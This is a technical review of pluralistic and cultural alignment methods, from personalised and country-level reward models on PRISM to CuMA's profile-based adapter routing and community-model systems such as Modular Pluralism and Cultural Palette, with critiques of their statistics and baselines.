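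*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found a small benefit from personal data, this time in models that write answers. The study invited 530 returning PRISM participants from 52 countries to compare four models without knowing which was which. One, the pooled model, was trained on everyone's PRISM preferences. Another, the personalised model, also had an input for each user, a weighted combination of shared components much like the weights in LoRe. Participants chose the personalised model's first response in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%. On a 100-point scale, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the original model and the pooled model 4.3 points above it, so pooled training alone achieved about three-quarters of the gain.

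The same experiment casts doubt on tests with simulated users, because a method can work well on simulated people without predicting the choices of the real people they stand for. A language model playing each participant ranked the four models in almost the right order overall. But when given the participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings on the favourite 69% of the time.

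*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) still relies on such tests to evaluate its method. Two of its three benchmarks construct user preferences from dimensions of answer quality, and the third combines the scores of pretrained reward models.

### Measurement error in small groups

Even a good test on real people says little about a small group if it contains few pairs. If a model has a true accuracy of $p$ and the test has $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

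$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points with 15 test pairs and 2.4 points with 400. With 15 pairs, a 95% range would run from about 35% to 85%, so the test could not distinguish a useful model from random guessing.

Pairs from the same conversation make the error larger, because they share a topic and often an answer. If each conversation supplies $m$ pairs and the model's errors within a conversation have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of pairs is

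$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

One PRISM turn with four rated answers yields six pairs. If pairs from the same turn have a correlation of 0.3, 400 pairs are equivalent to only 160 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.9 percentage points. Ryan and colleagues note that a PRISM user's preferences often concern the same topic, so 15 pairs may cover far fewer than 15 topics.

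The same problem affects methods that estimate uncertainty about a user's preferences. Lee and colleagues turn each of a newcomer's comparisons into a bell-shaped distribution over preferences and multiply the distributions together. Four comparisons with a variance of 4 each combine into an estimate with a variance of 1. That variance is right if the comparisons are independent, but too low if all four come from one conversation.

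Comparing two models on the same pairs is easier than measuring either one alone, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. Suppose a country-specific model and a pooled model rank 20% of pairs differently, and the country-specific model is two percentage points more accurate. With $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.2/n}$, so the gain is twice its standard error when $n$ is 2,000. Chile's 1,200 or so comparisons in PRISM would not be enough to detect the gain reliably, even if a developer used them all for testing. Community Alignment is large enough for this test.

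Measurement error also limits what *P-GenRM* can show about fairness to small groups. Zhang and colleagues grouped PRISM users with similar preferences into 50 clusters and measured accuracy in each. Clusters had between 18 and 930 samples, and their accuracies ranged from 58% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The average over clusters was almost the same as the average over samples, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the model doesn't favour large groups. But even if every cluster had the same true accuracy and 155 samples (the average size), chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The results are consistent with equal treatment, but differences of a few points for the smallest clusters would be too small to detect.

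Accuracy also has a ceiling below 100% because people are not fully consistent. In *PRISM-X*, the consistency between participants' ratings and their rankings corresponds to agreement on about 79% of pairs. If PRISM's labels are similarly noisy, a model with 65% accuracy is about halfway between chance (50%) and the best achievable score.

### From individuals to countries

A weight that is too noisy to help when fitted to one rater's labels might become useful when fitted to the pooled labels of all raters in a country. But countries are likely to differ less than individuals do, because people in the same country disagree with each other and their individual tastes partly cancel out.

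A standard statistical method, shrinkage, shows how these two effects compare. It combines a group's own estimate with the common one and gives the group's estimate the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across groups and $V$ is the error variance of the group's own estimate. A group with few labels has a large $V$, so its combined estimate stays close to the common one. If the total variation between people is 1, the combined estimate captures a share $\omega\tau^2$ of it.

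Suppose country accounts for 5% of the variance in how much people value formality, and one label measures a person's taste with an error variance of 20. The country figures assume 65 raters, as in Chile, who each give 19 labels.

| What the model estimates | True variance $\tau^2$ | Error variance $V$ | Weight $\omega$ | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's taste, 5 labels | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
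| One person's taste, 19 labels | 1 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| The country's average taste | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

The country's average is the most reliable of the three estimates, but it explains far less about what any one person prefers. So even if personal terms don't help, there could still be a country effect that only pooled labels would reveal. A large country effect would be less likely, though, because each person's taste includes whatever they share with others in their country, and RBD found no gain even for people with more than 200 pairs.

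*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average, to correct for how individual PRISM participants use the rating scale. Some people give high scores to everything, and others spread their scores widely. The correction reduced prediction error compared with a common fit for everyone once a person had supplied five ratings, while a separate fit for each person needed 20 to match the common fit. With about three ratings, shrinkage made predictions worse than the common fit. It can also make predictions worse for unusual raters, and overall it helped 72% of people and hurt 28%. Raj warns that if people from underrepresented populations supply fewer ratings, the method will pull them hardest towards the average.

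Raj also tested whether demographic groups could replace the personal corrections. Of six characteristics, including region, age and education, only gender had a statistically significant effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in how generously people rated. This is one of the few direct tests of group differences in PRISM, but it covers only how people use the rating scale. Two regions could use the scale in the same way and still prefer different answers. Adding ten points to all of a person's ratings doesn't change how they rank the answers, and Raj's correction left pairwise accuracy unchanged at 68.3%.

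A model can also add together separate adjustments for each group a rater belongs to. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model to compare language models, giving each one a general skill score plus adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. It can therefore make predictions for raters from a rare combination of groups by using adjustments estimated from the three larger groups. A reward model could add an adjustment for country in the same way. If a country had few labels, they would be needed only to estimate the differences that its raters' other characteristics don't explain.

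Group information can also be supplied in a model's prompt. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model judge a sample of PRISM comparisons. Its accuracy was 62.4% without any information about the user and 63.3% with demographic details that included location, religion and ethnicity. A person's own description of how an AI should behave raised it to 64.2%. In Ryan and colleagues' tests, demographic details added 3.3 points for the smallest of three Llama models and 1.3 for the next, but the largest did slightly worse with them. These judges used their existing associations with each group rather than learning from its labels, so an adapter or head trained on those labels could do better.

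The closest result for reward models trained on a country's labels is still the average gain of 0.3 points that Oh and colleagues got from plain tuning of Tülu 3. The choice of starting model may matter more. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that how closely scores matched the opinions of demographic groups depended mainly on the reward model and much less on the group.

RBD's Community Alignment results are weak evidence of how well it works for countries, because Eldagla and colleagues kept only the English-language data. That probably removed most of the French, Italian and Brazilian raters and much of the cultural variation the dataset was meant to capture. A better test would fit one deviation for each of the five countries and compare the results with those for random groups of the same size drawn from all five. This would separate the effect of culture from the effect of extra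 training.

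## How does a model choose adapters from a person's profile?

A developer can train a pool of adapters, rather than one per country, and let a router choose among them based on a user's profile, such as their country, religion and age. The router then needs no labels from a new user, and countries with similar values can use the same adapters. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CuMA* with a system called Cultural Mixture of Adapters. CuMA predicts people's survey answers and which response a person prefers, and it also writes responses. It is not a reward model and doesn't produce scores for training another model.

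### From a profile to two adapters

CuMA first writes the profile as a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A frozen text-embedding model turns the sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers, $u$. Similar descriptions get similar lists, so a profile that never appeared in training still gets a list close to those of some profiles that did.

The language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a hidden state $h$, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The router joins $h$ and $u$ into one list and computes a score for each of eight experts, all of them LoRA adapters:

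$$s = W_r\,[h \oplus u]$$

It keeps the two highest-scoring experts, a set $T$, and turns their scores into weights that sum to 1:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in T} e^{s_j}}$$

The layer's output is the frozen matrix's output plus the weighted sum of the two corrections:

$$h' = W_0 h + \sum_{i\in T} g_i\,B_i A_i h$$

If the top two scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Someone with a different profile may get different experts for the same question. CuMA repeats the choice for every token in every layer, so no single expert represents Thailand or Buddhists.

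In the router formula as written, a profile adds the same amount to an expert's score whatever the text is about, so the router could not learn that being Buddhist favours expert 3 over expert 5 for questions about marriage but expert 5 over expert 3 for questions about work. The implementation instead uses a small two-layer network, which can learn such combinations.

A router can also fall into using the same few experts, because only the experts it selects receive training and improve. CuMA discourages this with a load-balancing loss:

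$$L_{\text{lb}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of selections that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is its average routing probability. With eight experts in equal use, the loss is 1. If the same two experts always split the work equally, it is 4. Sun and colleagues multiply the loss by 0.01 and add it to the main loss. Even use disadvantages small groups, though, because a country with 1% of the data can't have an expert to itself if every expert handles an eighth of the selections.

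### The mean-collapse argument

Sun and colleagues argue that a dense model, which uses the same weights for everyone, suffers from "mean collapse" and learns an average of conflicting values that suits nobody. Their proof represents each group's values as a bell-shaped distribution around a centre and allows the dense model only one such bell. For two groups with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and population shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the best-fitting bell has its centre at

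$$\mu^* = \pi_1\mu_1 + \pi_2\mu_2$$

If the groups are equally large and their centres are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, views at the midpoint are about $2e^{-\delta^2/8}$ times as common as views at either centre. At $\delta = 6$ this ratio is about 2%, so the model has learned a position that almost nobody holds.

The proof assumes that the squared distance between group centres, in units of the spread within groups, is far larger than the number of dimensions. Sun and colleagues define this condition but never measure it on their data. The condition is demanding. When two equal groups are two standard deviations apart, group membership explains half of the variation between people along the line between the centres, yet people at the midpoint are still at least as common as people at either centre. If country explained 5% of the variation, as in the earlier shrinkage example, the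 centres would be less than half a standard deviation apart.

The proof also assumes that the model's distribution over answers has a single peak, but a language model's distribution can have several. Suppose half of all people answer 1 on a ten-point question and the other half answer 10. A language model can give each of those answers a probability of 50% and the answers between them zero. Without information about the user, it would still be wrong half the time, but its answers would not move to the middle.

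The argument fits a pooled reward model better because the model gives each answer only one score, in which opposite preferences average out. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for reward models that doesn't require wide separation. When raters come from several subgroups, a single Bradley–Terry model has a minimum error that no amount of data or network size can remove, and that error grows with the variance between the subgroups' preferences.

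A model that receives the profile still doesn't have to average across profiles. CuMA's training prompts contain the profile. Sun and colleagues describe no separate prompts for the dense models they compare with CuMA, so the single-adapter LoRA model apparently received the profile too. It could have learned a different answer for each profile. If it still did worse, the reason would have to be interference in shared weights, too little capacity or poor training.

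Sun and colleagues report that dense models spread their predictions more widely than CuMA, with an entropy of about 1.38 compared with 1.17, and present this as direct evidence of mean collapse. But a wide spread is correct when people with the same profile disagree. They also found that CuMA's written responses were more varied, with a larger share of distinct word pairs (0.52, compared with about 0.45).

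### Results on survey answers

*WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) turns the World Values Survey's answers from 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories into more than 20 million examples. In each one, a model must predict a participant's rating on a question from their demographic details. People with identical profiles often answer differently, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%.

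Accuracy also counts a slightly wrong answer the same as a very wrong one. The benchmark therefore uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to match people's actual answers, so lower is better. The table gives Sun and colleagues' results with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. MixLoRA and HydraLoRA also route between several low-rank parts, but their routers take only the hidden state as input.

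| Method | Trained weights, relative to the model | Accuracy | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0% | 31.68% | 0.385 |
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 0% | 34.92% | 0.286 |
| One LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 0.37% | 40.06% | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.54% | 0.223 |
| MixLoRA | 3.01% | 43.50% | 0.290 |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31% | 45.36% | 0.279 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | 49.02% | 0.198 |
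| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.64% | 0.188 |

CuMA leads full fine-tuning and HydraLoRA by about five points, but the methods train different numbers of weights. At rank 64, CuMA trains 11 times as many weights as the single adapter. The rank-8 version is a fairer comparison because its eight experts together have as many adapter weights as one rank-64 adapter, and it still leads the single adapter by nine points. However, the reported totals imply that about three-quarters of the rank-8 version's trained weights are in its routers. The number of trained weights alone can't explain CuMA's lead, because full fine-tuning trains every weight in the model and does worse.

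Weak baselines may explain part of it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the LoRA adapter reached 34.30%, below the 37.06% that the untrained model achieved with the profile in its prompt. Sun and colleagues give a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama, which is low for LoRA, so the adapter may have been undertrained. The results table also likely contains a copying error. On Community Alignment, LoRA has an accuracy of 38.53% with both Llama and Qwen, and DoRA, a LoRA variant, has 39.20% with both. Two different backbones are very unlikely to match twice to the second decimal.

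For written responses, Sun and colleagues trained CuMA further on preferences. In one version, GPT-4o judged whether each response suited the user's profile better than the original model's response, and training reinforced the responses that did well. GPT-4o also judged the final test, where CuMA beat the original model in 78.2% of cases on Community Alignment and 76.8% on PRISM. CuMA may therefore have learned to write responses that GPT-4o rates as suitable for a Thai Buddhist, for example, rather than responses that such a user would prefer.

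Five researchers checked 100 of these judgements and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. But they judged each response against the World Values Survey's description of the culture rather than their own preferences, so a response that treated the user as a typical member of the culture would have scored well. They rated CuMA's response above the original model's in 74% of cases and HydraLoRA's above it in 68%, a small difference for 100 samples. The preprint describes CuMA's performance as state of the art, but the abstract of the version published in July 2026 calls it "competitive".

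### What the profile adds to the router

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of CuMA and measured the effect on WorldValuesBench, again with Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Accuracy | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.64% | 0.188 |
| All eight experts active | 48.08% | 0.227 |
| No profile in the router | 47.08% | 0.197 |
| No profile in the router, no balancing loss | 45.26% | 0.266 |
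| No text in the router, generic prompt | 44.26% | 0.306 |
| No routing, no profile in the prompt | 32.15% | 0.352 |

Removing the profile from the router lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, about two-thirds of CuMA's lead over HydraLoRA. It hardly changed the earth mover's distance, but removing the balancing loss as well raised that distance much more. Most of CuMA's advantage in matching the spread of answers may therefore come from using its experts evenly. Sun and colleagues never removed the balancing loss alone, so its effect in the complete system is unknown.

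The router without a separate profile input still received information about the user, because the prompt contained the profile and a token's hidden state reflects the text before it. The same is presumably true of MixLoRA and HydraLoRA. The 3.6 points therefore measure the value of giving the router the profile a second time, in a separate input.

In the version without text in the router, Sun and colleagues also replaced the prompt that described the user with "You are a helpful assistant that answers survey questions honestly". The backbone therefore no longer received the profile, so the drop of 6.4 points can't be attributed to either change alone.

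### New profiles in familiar countries

To test generalisation, Sun and colleagues held out some combinations of attributes, such as age, gender and education, within each country. Average accuracy on these profiles was 48.06%, compared with 50.18% when training included them. Accuracy varied little between regions. In South and Southeast Asia, for example, it was 48.10%. But CuMA had trained on other people from the same countries. It might not have seen a 55-year-old Thai woman with a degree, for example, but it had seen other Thai participants. The experiment shows that CuMA can fill gaps within a country, but doesn't test how it handles a country with no data. Testing that would require holding out every participant from a country, such as Thailand.

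Sun and colleagues also averaged the routing weights for each of 65 countries and plotted the averages. The countries formed clusters resembling those on a well-known map of cultural values, with African and Islamic countries in one cluster and Confucian countries in another. Sun and colleagues conclude that the router learned which cultures share values. The clusters could also come from the text-embedding model, if it already placed descriptions of neighbouring countries close together. Plotting the weights of an untrained router would help distinguish these explanations.

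A second measurement shows that the router does respond to the topic. Different demographic groups shared an average of 76.4% of their experts for the same maths problem, but only 18.2% for survey questions. If the router picked two of the eight experts at random for each group, two groups would share 25% of them on average, so on questions about values the groups share almost nothing beyond the backbone. This limits interference between groups, but a group with few labels also gets little help from the others, even on questions where they agree.

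### If the experts ended in a reward head

Turning CuMA into a reward model would mean replacing its text output with a single score that depends on the profile:

$$r(x,y,u) = w\cdot e(x,y,u)$$

Training would use the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers, labeled by people with the given profile. Because CuMA chooses experts for each token, two answers to the same prompt can pass through different experts, which can bias the comparison. Suppose expert 1 adds one point to the score of every answer it processes. If both answers use expert 1, the point cancels out. If only one does, a pair that should be even becomes a 73% prediction for that answer. Training can correct this where labels are plentiful, but perhaps not for a rare profile. Choosing the experts once, from the prompt and profile, would avoid the problem because both answers would use the same experts.

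The language model that trains against this score would also need the profile. Otherwise it would receive a high reward for giving one user a formal answer and a low reward for giving another user the same answer, with no way to tell the users apart. Speed would matter too, since a reward model has to score every answer produced in training. Sun and colleagues measured a delay of 124.5 milliseconds before the first token for the rank-8 version of CuMA, compared with 45.5 milliseconds for plain LoRA.

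The closest existing system is DEM-MoE, described in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025). Its router uses the text and the rater's identity and demographics to activate two or three experts, and a linear head predicts a rating from the weighted sum of their outputs. Each rating is for a single text, such as a comment's toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5, so the head is similar to a reward head but has never been used to rank a chatbot's answers.

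DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group on the toxicity dataset, the largest of five. On a dataset of harmful conversations, where demographics barely predicted the ratings, it did worse than a Llama model tuned with LoRA. Routing by profile can only help where the profile helps predict the ratings. Xu, Derricks and colleagues also added artificial ratings from a language model that role-played people with given demographics. This helped on two of the datasets, but not on patients' views of doctors, which depend heavily on personal experience.

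Adding profiles can improve accuracy for reasons other than group differences. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models on demographic descriptions of raters in five tasks. Accuracy improved, but largely because the models learned how particular raters behave, which is possible when a profile is detailed enough to identify one person. DEM-MoE could do the same, since it receives the rater's identity directly and between 40% and 92% of the raters in its test sets also appeared in training. Recognising individuals would not have helped CuMA on held-out profiles, and its accuracy fell by only two points there, which limits how much recognition could have contributed to its accuracy.

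### Routing from the text or from past choices

A router can select adapters without a profile. *CALM*, by Shen, Cai and colleagues, selects experts using cultural signals in the text, such as idioms, honorifics and indirectness. This requires no personal data and can adapt to the situation, for example when a Thai user asks about an American wedding. But two people who type the same sentence get the same experts, and the signals may be weak in PRISM's English text.

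*MiCRo* combines the text with other information, and it is a reward model. Shen, Yao and colleagues trained several linear reward heads on the frozen backbone of a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with no information about who gave each label. A small router weights the heads' predictions according to the prompt $x$:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+)-r_k(x,y^-)\big)$$

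The router then learns to use stated context, such as a request for a humorous answer, from 50 labelled examples per attribute. For each example, the method computes a target for the weights by raising the weight of the heads that predicted the choice well:

$$\omega_k \propto f_k\,p_k^{1/\tau}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that head $k$ assigned to the actual choice, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights change faster. Shen, Yao and colleagues also tested setting the weights from 16 labelled choices, ignoring the context. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent on the HelpSteer2 and RPR datasets, averaged over attributes such as helpfulness, clarity and humour.

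| Source of the weights | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| None, a single head | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| The same weights for every prompt | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| The prompt and stated context | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| 16 labelled choices | 78.8 | 89.7 |

Past choices worked at least as well as a description of what the user wanted. But each "user" here is a single attribute, such as humour, so all of its choices follow the same criterion. Real people's choices are much noisier, as the tests of personal weights on PRISM showed. Naming a country is also a vaguer instruction than asking for humour, so stated context would probably help less for cultures.

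### Missing, wrong and private profiles

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may be incomplete, inaccurate or unavailable, but they don't report testing these cases. A developer could delete attributes at random during training so that the router learns to handle sparse profiles, such as "a resident of Thailand", and missing ones.

Incorrect profiles harm small groups most. Groups A and B from the first section have opposite preferences between the formal and the casual answer. Suppose each group has its own head, but the developer assigns some raters to the wrong group.

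| Raters assigned to the wrong group | Share of group B's training labels that come from A | Group A's score gap | Group B's score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | +2.2 | −2.2 |
| 10% | 31% | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 50% | +1.8 | 0 |

Because group A is four times as large as group B, a 10% error rate in group assignment means that nearly a third of the labels in group B's data come from group A. At 20%, group B's head learns no preference, while the preference learned by group A's head is only slightly weaker.

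Assigning a user to the wrong group also lowers accuracy when the model is in use. With two correctly trained heads, accuracy is 90% for users assigned to the right group and 10% for the rest. If 20% of users are in the wrong group, average accuracy falls to 74%, the same as for the pooled model. A user's past choices can correct such a mistake. Suppose a profile gives group A's head a weight of 0.8 and group B's head 0.2, but the user picks the casual answer, which A's head gave a 10% chance and B's head a 90% chance. With $\tau = 1$, *MiCRo*'s rule changes the weights to 0.31 and 0.69 after this single choice.

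Some errors arise before anyone trains a model. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues sorted free-text answers about gender into categories and sometimes had to interpret them. One participant complained about the question instead of simply answering it, and the researchers recorded him as male. Country can be ambiguous too, since a person born in Chile who lives in Canada could belong to either group.

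An accurate profile can still leave out what a person cares about. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues describe a retired man aged 55 to 64 who had a vocational education and had never married. He said he cared about people working together, which those details don't reveal. *Drift* (2025) also notes that PRISM participants' profiles may not match the preferences they expressed when rating answers.

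A router that relies on a profile can assume that each member of a group matches the group's average. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues warn that a deployed model should not always base its responses on demographics. Xu, Derricks and colleagues warn that their own approach may essentialise identity, treating a group's tendencies as part of who someone is. Sun and colleagues marked the question about potential risks as not applicable in the checklist published with *CuMA*.

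Religion, ethnicity and politics are among the attributes most likely to predict values, and among those people have most reason to keep private. A system could ask only for the user's country, or it could set the weights from the user's choices between sample answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that future work infer demographics implicitly. Users would then not have to fill in a form, but the system would be guessing their religion without asking, and they could not correct a guess they didn't know about.

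## Can separate community models do the work instead?

Adapters, heads and experts all belong to one network, so its developer decides which groups get their own part. In another design, each community has a whole language model, which passes comments to a larger model as text. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version, in which small community models comment on a question and a large main model writes the answer with their comments in its prompt. The main model can be a closed commercial product because its weights don't have to change. The system contains no reward model, so its results show how well community models help the main model write answers, not how well they score answers.

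### One question in three modes

One of their examples is whether to take down 4chan, an anonymous online forum known for harassment and conspiracy theories. Each community model first writes a comment. One stresses that private platforms may remove whatever they like, another says a shutdown would violate free speech, and a third says users would move somewhere more hidden.

In Overton mode, named for the range of views a society finds acceptable, the main model summarises all the comments. Its answer on 4chan describes a shutdown as a possible positive step, but also includes concerns about censorship, inconsistent moderation and users moving to less regulated sites. It also cites the First Amendment, which is of little use to a reader outside the United States.

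In steerable mode, the user names a value or a group. The main model picks the comment that best reflects it and answers from that comment alone. A user who asked for an answer based on free speech would probably get one built on the second comment.

Distributional mode tries to reproduce how a population would split. The main model answers the question once for each comment $m_i$, which gives a probability distribution $d_i$ over the possible answers. The system then averages these distributions, with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1:

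$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i d_i$$

Suppose three comments lead the main model to give "take it down" probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the three communities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population. Weighting by population gives a combined probability of 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.59. Probabilities share a common scale, so averaging them is simpler than averaging reward scores.

### Six models of American opinion

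Feng, Sorensen and colleagues made six community models by training Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from mostly American news outlets and social media. They used LoRA, so the community models are themselves adapters on a shared backbone, and only the main model is separate. They trained the community models to predict the next word, without preference labels.

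The table compares how two main models perform alone, with a prompt that asks for diverse views or names the relevant value or group, and with the community models. The first two tests use steerable mode, and the third uses distributional mode.

| Test | Main model | Alone | Prompted | With community models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a value supports or opposes an action, accuracy | Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 27.9% | 52.2% |
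| | ChatGPT | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Predicting a US group's most common survey answer, accuracy | Llama 2 13B | 44.8% | 45.6% | 50.8% |
| | ChatGPT | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Distance from countries' survey answers, lower is better | Llama 2 13B | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.286 |
| | ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

The largest gain is over a weak baseline. The first test has three possible answers, so Llama 2's 21% is below the 33% expected from random guessing. Part of the gain may come from the comments helping the model do the task at all.

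In Overton mode, the score is the share of values listed as relevant to a situation that appear in the answer. Community models raised this share from 17.1% to 29.4% with Llama 2 13B as the main model and from 19.3% to 36.3% with the 70-billion-parameter version, but lowered it from 16.8% to 15.0% with the 7-billion one. A small main model may not summarise well enough to benefit. Across all the main models, the final answer reflected only about 51% of the comments on average, and about a third of its sentences matched no comment, so a community's view can be missing from the answer even when the community has its own model.

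The survey results also need careful interpretation because the experiments weighted all communities equally by default. Six equally weighted models of American opinion brought the answers closer to those of people in Japan and Nigeria, although the gain was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%). Averaging tends to make answers less certain, which may account for part of the gain, as in Oh and colleagues' test on the same survey collection. Lower certainty can't explain the whole gain, because answers also moved closer to people's for versions of the main models without alignment training, and on another survey the community models barely changed the uncertainty of one such version.

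### Adding a model for a missing culture

To cover more of the world, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues trained a second set of models, one per continent, on CultureBank, a collection of cultural norms from online communities. Replacing the six political models with these did not help on the survey questions. With ChatGPT as the main model, the distance rose slightly, from 0.316 to 0.322. Using both sets together reduced it to 0.300.

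They also added one continental model at a time to the original six. The Asian model reduced the distance for Japan and India by an average of 5.2%, and the African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Alignment with unrelated countries stayed about the same, which suggests that it mattered which model was added, not only that one was added. The distances were around 0.3, so these reductions were only 0.015 to 0.02. If the experiment kept the default equal weights, the added model had a weight of one seventh and could change the probability of an answer by at most 14 percentage points.

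The design's main practical advantage is that it required no retraining of existing models. But the test covered four countries with two continental models, and a model of "Africa" does not represent any particular community in Nigeria or Kenya.

### What the community models cost

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues estimate that six 7-billion-parameter models add 10.4% to the computation of a 405-billion-parameter main model (6 × 7 ÷ 405). For steerable mode they estimate 1.7%, assuming that only one community model runs. But in their procedure all six generate comments before the main model selects one, so the 10.4% applies to steerable mode too.

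The estimate also omits extra work for the main model. Six comments of up to 512 tokens each can add about 3,000 tokens to its prompt, and in distributional mode it has to answer six times. The overhead is much larger with a smaller main model, since the six community models together have more than three times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several viewpoints, which avoids running a pool of models.

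Each community's model also needs a representative body of text, but the people who post online may differ from everyone else in their country. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, describes the assumption that each model represents its community well as strong and difficult to test. Jo instead trained a small language model directly on the shares of Americans who chose each survey answer. On new questions, its average distance from the real shares (on a different measure) fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 after. This approach requires survey data, but the developer can then check the model against people's answers.

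Even representative text is not a set of preference labels. It shows what people write, while a reward model has to predict which answer they would choose. A developer could turn a community model into a crude reward model by using the log probability that it assigns to an answer:

$$r_g(x,y) = \log p_g(y \mid x)$$

This score would be high for answers that resemble the community's own writing, but members of a sarcastic forum, for example, may still want polite answers from a chatbot. The score would also tend to fall with every extra word, so it would favour short answers whatever the community thought of them.

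### Can prompted characters replace trained models?

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the original community models on health questions, where culture and religion often matter. In Overton mode, asking the main model for diverse views usually worked better than using the community models. ChatGPT's answers covered 32.2% of the relevant values with such a prompt, 26.7% with no special instruction and 18.1% with community models. Modular Pluralism did relatively better in distributional mode. Replacing the political models with cultural ones raised coverage by 0.1 to 2.5 points on three main models.

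The coverage measure favours long answers, and ChatGPT's answers averaged 5.2 sentences with community models and 11.6 with the prompt. But the result also suggests that the main models lose values when they summarise the comments. The six comments together covered 47.8% of the values, while final answers from the eight aligned main models covered only 15–25%. Shetty and colleagues found that the main model's use of a comment depended on where the comment appeared in the prompt.

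They then replaced the trained community models with characters that the same Mistral-7B was prompted to play. GPT-4o picked the six most relevant characters for each situation, and their comments covered 44.2% of the values. Ten characters covered 49.4%. Training on community text therefore added less than four percentage points for the same number of comments.

Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, went further by generating new characters for every question. On Modular Pluralism's test situations, their system covered 30.0% of values with Llama 2 13B, compared with 22.2% for Modular Pluralism. However, the 22.2% comes from their rerun of Modular Pluralism. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues had reported 29.4% with the same main model, which would make the two systems almost equal.

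Prompted characters may differ from one another less than real populations do, and these coverage tests would miss that. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models answer the World Values Survey as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, then measured the average difference between the five sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The countries' most common answers differed by 44.1, while the best single model produced a difference of 36.1. Choosing the best combination of 18 models for the five roles added 1.65 points, and the answers became more alike when the models saw each other's answers. Models trained on each country's own data might preserve more of the difference, but the experiment did not include any.

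### Cultural Palette merges five continental models

In *Cultural Palette*, Yuan, Di and colleagues (2024) use community models for Africa, America, Asia, Europe and Oceania. They took 7,805 questions from PRISM and had GPT-4o write an answer to each question for each continent. They then trained each model on preference pairs in which its own continent's answer beat another continent's. These are preference labels of a kind, but they reflect how GPT-4o distinguishes an African answer from an Asian one.

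To answer a question for a country such as Thailand, all five models write drafts. A sixth model, the meta agent, rewrites the drafts from a Thai point of view and then gives a final answer. The meta agent is a merger of the other five. It keeps the backbone's shared weights and blends the continental models' feed-forward layers, the parts of a network that process each token separately:

$$\Theta^{\text{FFN}} = \sum_{c=1}^{5} G_c(P)\,\Theta_c^{\text{FFN}}$$

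The weights $G_c$ sum to 1 and depend on how closely the prompt $P$ matches a short description of each continent, so this router starts without any training of its own. Merging requires open models with the same architecture, so the main model cannot be closed.

The table shows how closely the systems matched survey answers in 18 countries, where 100 is a perfect match.

| System | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
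|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 63.76 | 61.18 |
| Asked for diverse views | 66.43 | 61.58 |
| Modular Pluralism | 73.82 | 69.51 |
| Cultural Palette | 75.90 | 73.64 |
| Cultural Palette without the drafts | 71.85 | 66.75 |
| Cultural Palette without the merging | 70.60 | 67.29 |

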